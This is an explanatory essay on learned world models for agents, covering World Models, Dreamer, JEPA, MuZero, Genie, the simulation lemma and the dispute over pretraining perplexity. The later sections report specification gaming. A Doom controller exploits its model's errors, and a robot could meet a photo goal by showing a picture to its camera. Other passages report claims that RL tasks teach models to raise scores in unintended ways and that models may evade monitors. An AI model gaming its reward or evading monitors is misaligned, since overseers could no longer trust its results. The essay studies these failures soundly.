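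An agent whose memory is part of the world it models must leave things out. A memory of N bits has 2ᴺ possible configurations. The world contains that memory and other things that can vary independently of it, so the world has more than 2ᴺ possible states. The agent must therefore treat some different states of the world as the same, just as a regulator with too few responses cannot counteract every disturbance.

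This causes trouble for learning by Bayes' rule, which assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses and adjusts them as evidence comes in. Most guarantees for this method assume that the true environment is one of the hypotheses, an assumption called *realizability*. Suppose pushes succeed half the time, but the robot considers only success rates of 40% and 60%. Its confidence will swing between these two wrong hypotheses forever.

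Even without realizability, there is a limit on how much worse a robot can predict than each of its hypotheses. If we measure error as the total bits of surprise at what happens, a robot that starts by giving a hypothesis a probability of 1/8 will never do more than 3 bits worse than that hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant warn that the robot may still be badly wrong about hidden quantities and about what causes what.

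AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. But no program can compute AIXI itself, so the agent is more powerful than any environment it considers. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that a world containing a second AIXI is not among the first agent's hypotheses, so guarantees that assume the true world is among them do not apply.

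Sometimes no model of any size can be accurate. Demski and Garrabrant describe someone mapping the final route of a road while it is still under construction. If the builders see the map and are determined to prove it wrong, every map will be inaccurate. Game theory deals with similar conflicts by having the players choose at random. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player should make each move a third of the time.

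Demski and Garrabrant also argue that a fully detailed model of the world would have to include a model of the agent as big as the agent itself, and that "an agent can't fit inside its own head". Minsky seems to contradict this, holding that a machine can have a model of itself that is complete in every detail without paradox. A Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, can print a full description of itself and also perform any other computation, so the description does not take up the whole machine. The machine could then use the description to calculate what it would do in a hypothetical situation.

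The two claims are compatible if we distinguish a machine's design from its current state. A design can be short, since one line can describe a million identical memory cells, but recording their current contents generally takes another million cells. Minsky accepted a limit of this kind. He wrote that a machine can't analyse exactly what it is doing at every step, because it would never get past the first one, although with enough memory it could examine a recorded earlier state in full. His argument also concerns only the machine, and a complete description of a robot contains no information about its surroundings, such as a door.

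An agent could similarly have a short, correct description of the whole world. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that knows the true laws of physics and the world's initial conditions, but can work out the consequences only very roughly. Standard Bayesian theory doesn't allow for such an agent, because it assumes that a reasoner knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The agent's description would be metaphysically adequate, but it would be little help in finding a route to room B, which requires a model in terms of rooms and doors. Demski and Garrabrant note that we have no good general account of how an agent should move between such a model and a more detailed one, or what it should do when they conflict.

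McCarthy and Hayes assumed that the universe is too large to describe completely, and planned to give a program only some facts about each situation. In their example, Mr Smith considers an offer of $250 for his car. The situation in which he accepts is not fully defined, since nobody can say, for instance, what mood he would be in or how quickly he would get back to his office. But he knows enough about it to turn the offer down.

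## How agents learn a world model, and what the model is asked to match

McCarthy and Hayes expected a programmer to decide which facts about a situation a program should have. Most agents with an explicit model now learn it from data. The information such a model keeps depends largely on its *loss*, a measure of its errors that training is meant to reduce. The model may omit a distinction that has little effect on the loss, even if that distinction matters a lot to the agent's goals. Researchers have mainly trained models to match one of four things: the agent's observations, features computed from those observations, the rewards and values relevant to the agent's choices, or video of a world that someone can explore.

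### An encoder, a predictor and two ways to use them

Nearly all these models have the same basic parts. In Zhu's notation, an *encoder*, φ, turns the agent's history into an internal state, zₜ = φ(hₜ), which is usually a list of numbers. A *predictor* then gives the probability of the next internal state given the current one and an action, p(zₜ₊₁ | zₜ, aₜ). The model may also compute other outputs from z, such as the expected reward or a predicted camera image.

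The agent constructs its internal state z, which need not match the environment's state s one to one. Some encoders use only the latest observation. If the door robot's camera can't see the door, such an encoder leaves z with no information about the door, and no predictor can recover it from z. Other encoders combine the previous z with the last action and the new observation, so they can learn to approximate a belief state.

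An agent can use a learned model to plan. It predicts the results of many possible sequences of actions, scores them, carries out the first action of the best sequence, and plans again after the next observation. Alternatively, the agent can train a policy inside the model by reinforcement learning, then use that policy to act in the real environment without planning. Planning can adapt at once to a new goal but takes computation before every action, while a trained policy acts quickly but may be useless for goals it wasn't trained on.

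To learn the results of actions, a model needs recordings that include the actions, and such recordings are much scarcer than ordinary video. Zhu points out that a model trained on video alone averages over whatever the people or robots in it tended to do.

### Reconstructing what the agent sees

In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed pairing a network that predicts the agent's future inputs with another that chooses its actions. David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for video games in *World Models* (2018). Their encoder compressed each image of 64 by 64 pixels into 32 or 64 numbers, and a *decoder* rebuilt the image from them. Both learned by reducing

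loss = ‖o − decoder(z)‖² + penalty

The first term is the sum of the squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels. The penalty keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal, which makes the decoder more robust to unrealistic values the predictor might produce.

The predictor was a recurrent network, which carries a memory, h, from one step to the next. It predicted the next z as a mixture of several bell curves because some events are all or nothing. For example, a monster in a game either fires or doesn't, and an average of those two outcomes wouldn't describe either one.

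The controller chose actions by taking weighted sums of z and h. In a car-racing game, it had 867 adjustable numbers, compared with about 4.8 million in the rest of the agent. Ha and Schmidhuber kept the controller small because large networks are difficult to train on rewards, since it is hard to tell which of many actions earned a reward. They trained the large parts on images and actions alone, and used rewards only to train the controller.

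After learning from 10,000 random drives, the agent averaged 906 points, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. A controller that received z but not h wobbled on corners and averaged 632. The agent did not plan, so h helped only by supplying information about what was likely to happen next. In a second game, based on *Doom*, the controller learned to dodge fireballs entirely inside the model. The researchers had added randomness to the model so that the controller could not easily exploit the model's errors. The controller then survived for about 1,100 steps in the real game, more than the 750 required for success.

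Reconstruction can lose small but important objects because they contribute little to the loss. Ha and Schmidhuber found that their encoder reproduced unimportant brick patterns on the walls in *Doom* but failed to reproduce important tiles on the road in the racing game. Suppose the door robot's lamp covers four pixels of a 64-by-64 image. Under squared error, getting all four completely wrong adds about as much to the loss as making every pixel in the image wrong by 3% of its range. An encoder with limited capacity may therefore lower its loss more by improving the wallpaper than by representing the lamp.

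Training the encoder to predict rewards as well would direct it towards relevant details. However, Ha and Schmidhuber noted that the encoder might then need retraining for each new task.

Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed the approach furthest with Dreamer, a series of agents that train their policies inside a learned model. Dreamer 3 learned to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from about 1,400 hours of its own play. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) introduced Dreamer 4 in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. It learned the same task from 2,541 hours of recordings of human players, without playing the game during training. The team trained it this way because letting a partly trained robot experiment in the real world may be slow or unsafe.

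Dreamer 4's encoder learns to rebuild images after the researchers have hidden up to 90% of their patches. Its loss combines the squared pixel error with a measure of how similar two images look. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the predictor to remove noise. They blend the correct next z with random numbers,

z̃ = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × z

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). The predictor receives z̃, the earlier frames and the actions, and outputs its estimate ẑ of the clean z. The basic loss is ‖ẑ − z‖², with more weight on cases where τ is high, since from pure noise there is less to learn. An additional loss teaches the predictor to remove noise in a few large steps. It can then generate a new frame from pure noise in four steps, fast enough for a person to play inside the model in real time.

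The researchers next add outputs for actions, rewards and values. The policy first imitates the human players and then improves by practising in the model. To keep the model's predictions from becoming too optimistic, the researchers withhold the agent's task from the predictor, so the task can affect predictions only through the agent's actions. They also train the predictor on an even sample of the recordings, whereas the imitation stage uses the stretches in which players accomplished a task.

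Over 1,000 hour-long games, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90%, made an iron pickaxe in 29% and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and trained only to imitate the players, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find a diamond, so even a 0.7% success rate shows that a policy can learn very long tasks inside a model.

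Hafner and colleagues also argue that reconstructing video lets a model learn mostly from recordings without actions. They gave the model all the video but only 100 hours of the matching actions. This produced 85% of the improvement from the full set of actions by one measure of image accuracy, and all of it by another. In another test, they supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape. The model still responded fairly accurately to actions in two very different-looking realms that it had seen only in video without actions.

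Dreamer 4's model has two acknowledged weaknesses. Its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change by themselves. Inventory icons take up little of the screen, so they may have the same problem as the lamp. The model's extra accuracy also makes it slower to generate experience than earlier Dreamers, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview with later updates.

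### Predicting features instead of pixels

LeCun thinks that reconstructing images wastes effort on details that nobody could predict. In 2022 he proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture*, or JEPA, which predicts the encoder's output for a missing or future part of the scene. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a field of grass, where a model that predicts pixels must predict the position of every blade, while a JEPA can ignore the blades and represent the path of a moving object.

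V-JEPA 2 first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. In each training step, the researchers hide parts of a video y to produce x, and reduce

loss = ‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

E is the encoder, P is the predictor, and Δ marks the missing parts. The bars with subscript 1 denote the sum of absolute differences. Ē is a slowly changing copy of the encoder that follows a moving average of E. Training does not adjust Ē directly to make the predictions easier.

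The copy is there to prevent *collapse*, in which the encoder gives every image the same features, making the predictions perfect and the model useless. Partial collapse is also a danger, because a feature that is hard to predict adds to the loss whether the agent needs it, like the position of a door, or doesn't, like the position of a blade of grass. Suppose one feature of the door robot's z is 1 when the door is open and 0 when it is closed. After a push, the best single prediction is 1, which is wrong by 0.2 on average. That error would vanish if the encoder didn't represent the door.

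To add actions, Assran and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with a record of the arm's movements. The predictor learned to predict the features of the next frame, and to predict two steps ahead from its own output, which reduces the build-up of errors.

The robot's goal is a picture, which the planner encodes as z_goal. The planner then searches for actions that minimise the distance between the predicted features and z_goal. It draws random action sequences from normal distributions, keeps those that bring the prediction closest to the goal, shifts the distributions towards them and draws again. After several rounds, the robot carries out the first action and repeats the process. This method needs no reward, and the robot can use the same model for any goal that someone can photograph.

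The researchers tried this on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. The arm reached within 4 cm of its target positions. It could also pick up an object and place it elsewhere, though the researchers had to supply pictures of two intermediate stages. The method had the highest success rate on every object-handling task, ahead of a policy trained by imitation and a planner that used Nvidia's video generator Cosmos. The model's predictions were still imprecise. In one example, the action it rated best had the right direction but only about half the correct length.

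More recent JEPAs prevent collapse by requiring the features to follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread in every direction, which rules out identical features for every image. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that under certain conditions such a model recovers the variables that produced the observations. The variables must have a Gaussian distribution that doesn't change over time, and each step must add random noise to them. The guarantee doesn't hold for any other distribution, even one that stays the same over time while each step adds noise.

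Even then, the model recovers the variables only up to a rotation. If a robot arm has two joints with angles θ₁ and θ₂, the features might be (θ₁ + θ₂)/√2 and (θ₁ − θ₂)/√2. No information is missing, and Klindt and colleagues prove that an agent can plan optimally with such features. But no single feature represents the first joint. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a training method meant to recover each variable separately.

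The conditions also limit how an agent can gather its data. According to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026), Klindt and colleagues tested the theory on images of a simulated arm with two joints. When the training data covered the arm's positions evenly, the features accounted for about 95% of the variation in the true joint angles. When the data came from an agent pursuing goals, which kept the arm in a narrow range of positions, they accounted for at most 50%. An agent that is good at one task may therefore be a poor source of data for a general model.

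The theorem does not apply to the door robot's world, because a door that is either open or closed does not have a Gaussian distribution. A rule about the spread of features also does not ensure that the features are useful. The lamp is perfectly predictable and the door is not, so an encoder with room for only one of them would achieve a lower loss by encoding the lamp.

One remedy is to train the encoder on actions and prediction together. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) trains a single model to predict its next features and generate suitable actions, while keeping the features Gaussian. The model can act directly, or it can propose actions and use its predictor to choose among them. Compared with earlier JEPAs, it planned 32 times faster and raised the success rate of planning from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

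LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop the approach. The company raised $1.03 billion in its first funding round, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

### Predicting only rewards, values and policies

A more radical way to avoid irrelevant detail is to train the model only on quantities that planning uses. DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learned to play Go, chess, the Japanese game shogi and 57 Atari video games in this way. From the encoder's output, it predicts several steps ahead for a given series of actions. At each step it outputs the immediate reward, the value of the position and a policy for the next action. The loss adds up the errors in all three:

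loss = sum over steps of (reward error + value error + policy error)

The reward targets come from actual play, and the value targets come from the rewards or final results that followed. The policy is trained to match how strongly the planner favored each action after its search. No term in the loss requires z to resemble a board or a screen.

MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi, even though AlphaZero planned with the rules of each game and MuZero had to learn a model to replace them. MuZero's designers reasoned that planning requires only estimates of how good a position is, how good the last action was and which action to try next, and that modeling anything else uses capacity without improving the choice of action.

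Christopher Grimm and colleagues gave this reasoning a precise form in 2020, as the *value equivalence principle*. Let v be a function that assigns a number to each state, and let r(s, a) be the expected reward for an action. For a policy π, define

(Tv)(s) = the sum over a of π(a | s) × [r(s, a) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) × v(s′)]

This is the expected reward for one step plus the discounted average of v at the next state. A model is *value equivalent* to the environment, for a set of policies and a set of functions, if replacing r and P with the model's rewards and probabilities leaves Tv unchanged at every state for every policy and function in those sets.

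A value-equivalent model can be badly wrong about how the world works. Suppose again that the door robot earns 1 for every step that ends in room B, with γ = 0.9. Under its best policy, the value is 8.78 when the robot is in room A with the door closed, and 10 in every other situation. Now consider a model that matches the environment, including its rewards, except that a successful push puts the robot directly in room B. Being in room B has the same value as being in room A with the door open, so the model is value equivalent for that policy and value function, and the robot can use it to correctly calculate the value of a push.

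Adding more functions exposes the mistake. If v is 1 in room B and 0 in room A, then Tv for a push from room A is 0 in the environment but 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the model. If the sets include every policy and every function, only a model with the true rewards and transition function passes. For example, a function that is 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere reveals the probability of reaching that state. Letcher and colleagues use much the same fact to recover the dynamics from an agent's values for many goals.

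MuZero's original predictor also gives only one next z for each action, with no probabilities. After a push, its best prediction is a z with a value of about 9.76, the probability-weighted average of 10 for an open door and 8.78 for a closed one. This value is right for deciding whether to push, but the z corresponds to neither position of the door.

A model trained on one reward may lose everything unrelated to that reward, so the agent might need retraining before it could deliver the customer's parcel on green. Zhu calls a representation *control sufficient* if an agent using it can do as well as one using its whole history. A model that meets this standard for one task may not meet it for another.

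Later systems combine these targets with broader ones. Dreamer 4 predicts rewards and values from a state representation already trained on a large amount of video. This preserves information that the current reward doesn't require, but it takes a much larger model.

### Generating interactive video

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a person or an agent can move through, and the company wants them partly for training agents. When it announced Genie 2, Google DeepMind (2024) argued that a shortage of rich and varied environments had held back the training of general agents. A generator could supply an unlimited number of such environments. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a broader bet by DeepMind and OpenAI that a network given enough video, simulations and other data will form a world model by itself, without the new architecture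 that LeCun thinks is necessary.

Genie 2 was a diffusion model, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 2 can generate interactive 3D worlds* (2024). Such models learn to turn noise into images. In a common version of the training, which Hafner and colleagues describe, x₁ is a real image or video, x₀ is noise, and x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁ is a blend. The network f learns by reducing

loss = ‖f(x_τ, τ) − (x₁ − x₀)‖²

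so that it can point from any blend towards a clean picture. Starting from different noise produces different pictures. After a push, such a model can therefore show an open door on some runs and a closed one on others, whereas a model trained to give a single prediction with the least squared error would show a blurred mixture.

This loss rewards frames that are likely given the earlier frames the model can use. It does not directly require a door to be in the same position when the camera returns to it. The Decoder reports that Genie 3, released in August 2025, generated each frame from up to a minute of earlier ones. A model with this limit can replace a door last shown 70 seconds ago with any other door that suits the room. Small errors also build up because each new frame depends on frames the model generated. Hafner and colleagues found that the usual loss made this buildup worse in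 long videos, and that predicting and scoring the clean frame directly improved the results considerably.

Published figures for how long Genie's worlds stay consistent vary. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) announced that the model's worlds ran at 24 frames per second and stayed consistent for a few minutes. TechSpot later reported a talk in which Google put the figure at a few seconds for the initial release and about a minute for an improved version. Google DeepMind unveiled Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. It also generates sound, and users can change the weather or add characters by typing while the simulation runs.

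Genie 4 relies on Google's Gemini models to help keep its worlds coherent. A Gemini model plans the steps of an event and checks the frames that Genie generates. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a robotics experiment in which Gemini breaks a task into steps and passes them to Genie as captions during the simulation. Some of the knowledge of what should happen next is therefore in Gemini rather than in the video generator.

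According to the same page, visual details and objects can still drift, especially in long simulations or when the user moves around a scene. Interactions among several independent agents also remain difficult. These weaknesses matter more for a robot that has to learn where it left its tools than for a person exploring a fantasy landscape.

The available actions also limit what an agent can learn in a generated world. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Genie 3 with Dreamer 4 on *Minecraft* tasks because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one general "interact" button. If the door robot had a single button for both pushing and pulling, it could not learn how they differ.

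## What makes a model successful

A world model is *successful* if an agent using it achieves its goals nearly as well as an agent that knew the true dynamics. Designers train world models to predict pixels, features or rewards. Accurate prediction and success often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose a robot has to push doors open to reach a room, and its model gives each push a 0.6 chance of working when the true chance is 0.8. The robot will still take the quickest route. A model that is wrong about only one step in a hundred can make an agent fail if that step is critical.

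### What a wrong model can cost

The *simulation lemma* limits how much a policy's value in a model can differ from its value in the world. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced it in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002) to determine when an exploring agent had learned enough to rely on its model.

Let ε be the largest share of probability that the model puts in the wrong place, for any state and action. If pushes succeed 80% of the time and the model's figure is 70%, ε is 0.1. If no reward is larger than R in either direction, the lemma, as *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) states it, is

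|value in the world − value in the model| ≤ 2γεR/(1 − γ)²

for every policy. To prove it, call the largest gap for any starting state G, and follow the policy for one step. The model sends at most ε of the probability to the wrong states. The values of two states can differ by at most 2R/(1 − γ), so this costs at most 2εR/(1 − γ). The rest of the gap comes from the states that follow and is at most G. Both parts lie one step in the future, so G ≤ γ(2εR/(1 − γ) + G), and solving for G gives the lemma.

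An agent that picks the policy with the highest value in the model can lose up to twice this amount, because the model may overestimate that policy and underestimate the truly best one, each by as much as the lemma allows. Ravindran and Barto's bound for averaged models has the same form.

The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the *effective horizon*, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the bound grows with the square of this horizon. With a longer horizon, the model has more steps on which to make errors, and each error can reduce the agent's reward over more later steps. Errors in predicted rewards are less serious because they don't put the agent in the wrong state.

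Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stands on a platform, but at each step it has a 1% chance of falling through a trapdoor and earning nothing more. The robot's model leaves out the trapdoor.

| γ | Effective horizon | Value in the model | Value in the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000 | 91 |

With the same small error, the robot earns 8% less than predicted over the short horizon and 91% less over the long one. In the last row, the lemma's bound on the gap is 9,990 (half the general figure, because no reward here is negative), although the robot can't earn more than 1,000. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) removes this excess with a bound that grows sublinearly with ε. The trapdoor is the worst case because no error can do more harm than one that ends all reward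 immediately.

Model errors matter much less in the door robot's world. If the robot earns 1 for every step that ends in room B and γ is 0.9, its value behind a closed door is 8.78. A model that gives each push a 0.7 chance of success puts the value at 8.63. The gap is only 0.15, while the lemma's bound is 9, because the robot can push again after a failed push and loses only one step. Model errors therefore do the most harm where the agent can't undo a mistake.

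The lemma also requires the model to be nearly right for *every* state and action, but training can at best make errors small on average over the data. The survey gives a second version of the lemma for this case. Its bound has one term for the model's average error and another for how much the agent's policy differs from the policy that collected the data. Both terms grow with the square of the effective horizon, which is why some researchers, when training a policy in a learned model, run the policy for fewer than ten steps at a time before returning to real data.

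### Average accuracy can rank models wrongly

Even a fair measure of average error may give the less useful model a better score. Suppose model X predicts the door robot's lamp perfectly but assigns a probability of 0.2 to a push opening a closed door. Model Y assigns the correct probability, 0.8, but its predictions of the lamp's colour are random. Both models are otherwise correct, and one step in ten is a push on a closed door.

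The usual loss is the average of −log₂ p, in bits, where p is the probability the model gave to what happened. X's loss on the lamp is zero. Its average loss on a push is 0.8 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.8) = 1.92 bits, or 0.19 bits per step averaged over all steps. Y's loss is 1 bit per step on the lamp and 0.07 on pushes, for a total of 1.07. A perfect model's loss would be 0.07. By this measure, X is much better than Y.

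Now suppose the robot can either push the door once or call a porter, who comes half the time and always opens it when he does. X gives pushing a 0.2 chance of success, so a robot using X calls the porter and gets through half the time. Y gives pushing a 0.8 chance, so a robot using Y pushes and gets through 80% of the time. If the task were instead to stop when the lamp is green, X would be the more useful model. If there were no porter, the robot would push whichever model it used, and X's error would make no difference, because an error matters only when it is large enough to change a decision.

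Designers improve a model's predictions of the next step in the hope of improving the agent's performance. Lambert, Amos and colleagues found in their experiments that better predictions did not always come with better performance, a problem they named objective mismatch (*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, 2020). A model can guide an agent well through one task without being accurate everywhere, but even a model that is accurate almost everywhere may fail if its errors are in the small region that the task depends on.

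Lambert and colleagues proposed giving some training steps more weight than others. That helps when the important events are rare, but it would do little to bring Y's loss below X's. The lamp changes at every step, including those when the robot pushes, so Y would have the lower loss only if pushes received more than 83% of the total weight. It would be better to give less weight to the lamp itself, but the designer would have to know that no goal will involve it.

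The agent's behaviour also affects which errors matter. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues observed in *Mismatched No More* (2021) that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong, or may never encounter the errors of a poor one. They therefore trained the model and the policy together on a single objective, which sets a lower limit on the agent's expected reward in the real environment. An algorithm loosely based on this objective performed about as well as earlier methods, and better on some tasks that required hard exploration.

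Accuracy still matters. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, in Bayesian theory, single-step transitions contain everything an agent needs to learn both the dynamics and the best policy. A model that was right about both the lamp and the push would be the best guide to every task. Mismatch arises because real models have limited capacity and data, so improving accuracy in one place may reduce it in another. The same survey cites evidence that further gains in accuracy can improve the policy less and less.

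The mismatch also matters more when the environment changes. An agent with one task can tolerate a model that is accurate only along its usual route. According to *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025), this becomes a serious weakness after such a change, because the agent then needs accurate predictions in places it has rarely visited. Sending the agent wherever its model makes errors does not reliably fix this. If the door robot's lamp were replaced with one that flickered at random, a robot looking for errors could watch the lamp forever and never learn about the door.

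A direct way to evaluate world models is to measure the success of agents that use them. *World-in-World* (2025) did this with video models. Agents used the models to predict the results of possible actions before choosing one, and the benchmark mainly measured whether they completed their tasks. Better-looking video did not ensure more success, and how correctly the video responded to the agent's actions mattered more. Further training on recordings of actions also helped more than switching to a stronger video generator. Such scores depend on the tasks and the agent's planning method, so they don't measure a model's quality in general. In October 2026, Zhu still listed the evaluation of world models for decision-making as an open challenge.

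### The dispute over perplexity

The largest AI companies are now arguing about a version of the same question. Developers first train a language model to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a vast amount of text. After this *pretraining*, they use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems and carry out tasks. *Perplexity* measures how well the pretrained model predicts. It equals 2ᴸ, where L is the average loss in bits, so perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. X's perplexity would be 1.14 per step and Y's 2.10.

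Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in November 2026 that companies should use perplexity to compare their models and to set common limits on development. His paper for OpenAI, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports the logarithm of perplexity for the company's models, measured on its own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could make good use of step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI began to produce groundbreaking results on open problems in mathematics when it upgraded to a model that scored about 0.76.

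Pachocki argues that many abilities have emerged from progress on one measure, pretraining loss, though nobody could predict which would appear at which score. He expects more at around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know which. Companies would agree not to pass a given limit on this measure until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. They may reach the limit soon. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year.

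Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool, but argued that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His strongest evidence sets OpenAI's own figures beside the models' scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* report the numbers:

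| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. OpenAI had trained o1 and o3 by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. This training hardly changed their loss. To see how this is possible, suppose two copies of the door robot have the same, perfectly accurate transition table. One looks only one step ahead. Behind a closed door, it finds that no action will put it in room B on the next step, so it has no reason to push. The other predicts equally well but looks two steps ahead. It finds that pushing and then moving works 80% of the time, so it usually gets out.

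The figures also offer some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both lack the long reasoning of o1 and o3, and of the two, GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and is more capable. In Kaplan's summary, loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the measure. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his argument that a developer could change the training to raise the loss without weakening the model. For example, if we removed the lamp from a perfect model of the door robot's world, its loss would rise from 0.07 to 1.07 bits per step, but it would be just as useful for reaching room B. A limit on pretraining alone might also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed tasks can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. According to the same report, Anthropic has evidence that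 faulty training tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

The two sides agree more than their proposals suggest. Pachocki acknowledged that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity, that companies' figures are hard to compare because they use different data, and that nobody knows the lowest achievable score. He proposed basing limits on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would track loss alongside the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitors and how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI's pretraining loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, so anyone tracking only that loss would have missed most of the progress in those years.

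Researchers can also predict success without going through loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple formula relates the training budget directly to accuracy on several common tests. The formula holds when the ratio of training text to model size stays fixed, so it works for one training recipe at different scales but can't predict a change in the recipe like the one that produced o1.

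### Goals met in the model but not in the world

An agent that plans or practises inside a model favours the actions that earn the most reward there, and those actions may score well only because the model is wrong. Suppose a planner compares ten plans, each with a true 0.5 chance of success. The model estimates each plan's chance as either 0.4 or 0.6, at random, so its errors average zero. But the planner picks the plan with the highest estimate, and in 1,023 cases out of 1,024 at least one plan has an estimate of 0.6. The planner therefore almost always chooses a plan that the model overestimates, and comparing more plans makes this even more likely.

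In 2018, Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent to dodge fireballs inside a model of a game based on *Doom*. A setting called the *temperature* controlled how random the model's predictions were. They trained a controller at each temperature, then tested it in the real game, where a random player survives for about 210 steps.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the model | Steps survived in the game |
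|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller had a nearly perfect score in the model but did worse than random play in the game. It had found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing, and it could make fireballs vanish as they formed. The controller received the model's internal memory as an input, which made such tricks easier to find. Raising the temperature added randomness that made the tricks unreliable, so the controller had to learn to dodge. Too much randomness made the model too difficult to learn from. Scores in the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, so Ha and Schmidhuber had to use the real game to find that 1.15 was the best temperature.

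Besides adding randomness, we can keep a policy from exploiting the model's errors by correcting the model where the policy takes the agent. *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning* treats training as a game between two players. One chooses a policy that maximises reward in the model, and the other adjusts the model to fit real data gathered with that policy. When neither can improve, the model is accurate in the places the policy visits, so the policy can no longer exploit errors there. This method requires the agent to try its policies in the world, which may be dangerous for a robot. An agent that must learn from a fixed set of recordings can instead train several models and avoid plans on which they disagree, though this doesn't protect it from errors the models share.

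### When the model's terms change

An agent can also lose its goal when someone improves its model. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's *ontology* is the set of things and states its model uses to describe the world. If the agent's goal refers to those states, and a better model has different ones, the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. Suppose the door robot's goal is to be in the state "room B", and its designers install a new model whose states are lists of a thousand numbers learned from video. No number on the list means "room B", so the robot can predict better than before but can't tell which predicted states to aim for.

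De Blanc suggested translating between the old and new models with a mapping, probabilistic where necessary, that approximately preserves their structure (an approximate homomorphism). The agent can then value each new state by the old states that correspond to it.

But structure alone doesn't distinguish the door robot's two rooms, so the robot might adopt a translation that swaps them, go to room A and stay there. It needs something else to specify the goal, such as examples of room B that its designers have labelled.

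Designers can avoid part of the problem by stating the goal as an observation instead of in the model's terms. Assran and colleagues' robot arm has a photograph as its goal, and any new encoder can process the same photograph. But the encoder still determines which scenes count as close to the photograph. If its features leave out the lamp, the robot will accept a red lamp when the photograph shows a green one. The robot could also achieve a goal of this kind by holding a picture of room B in front of its camera.

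### Reading a fact from an unfamiliar model

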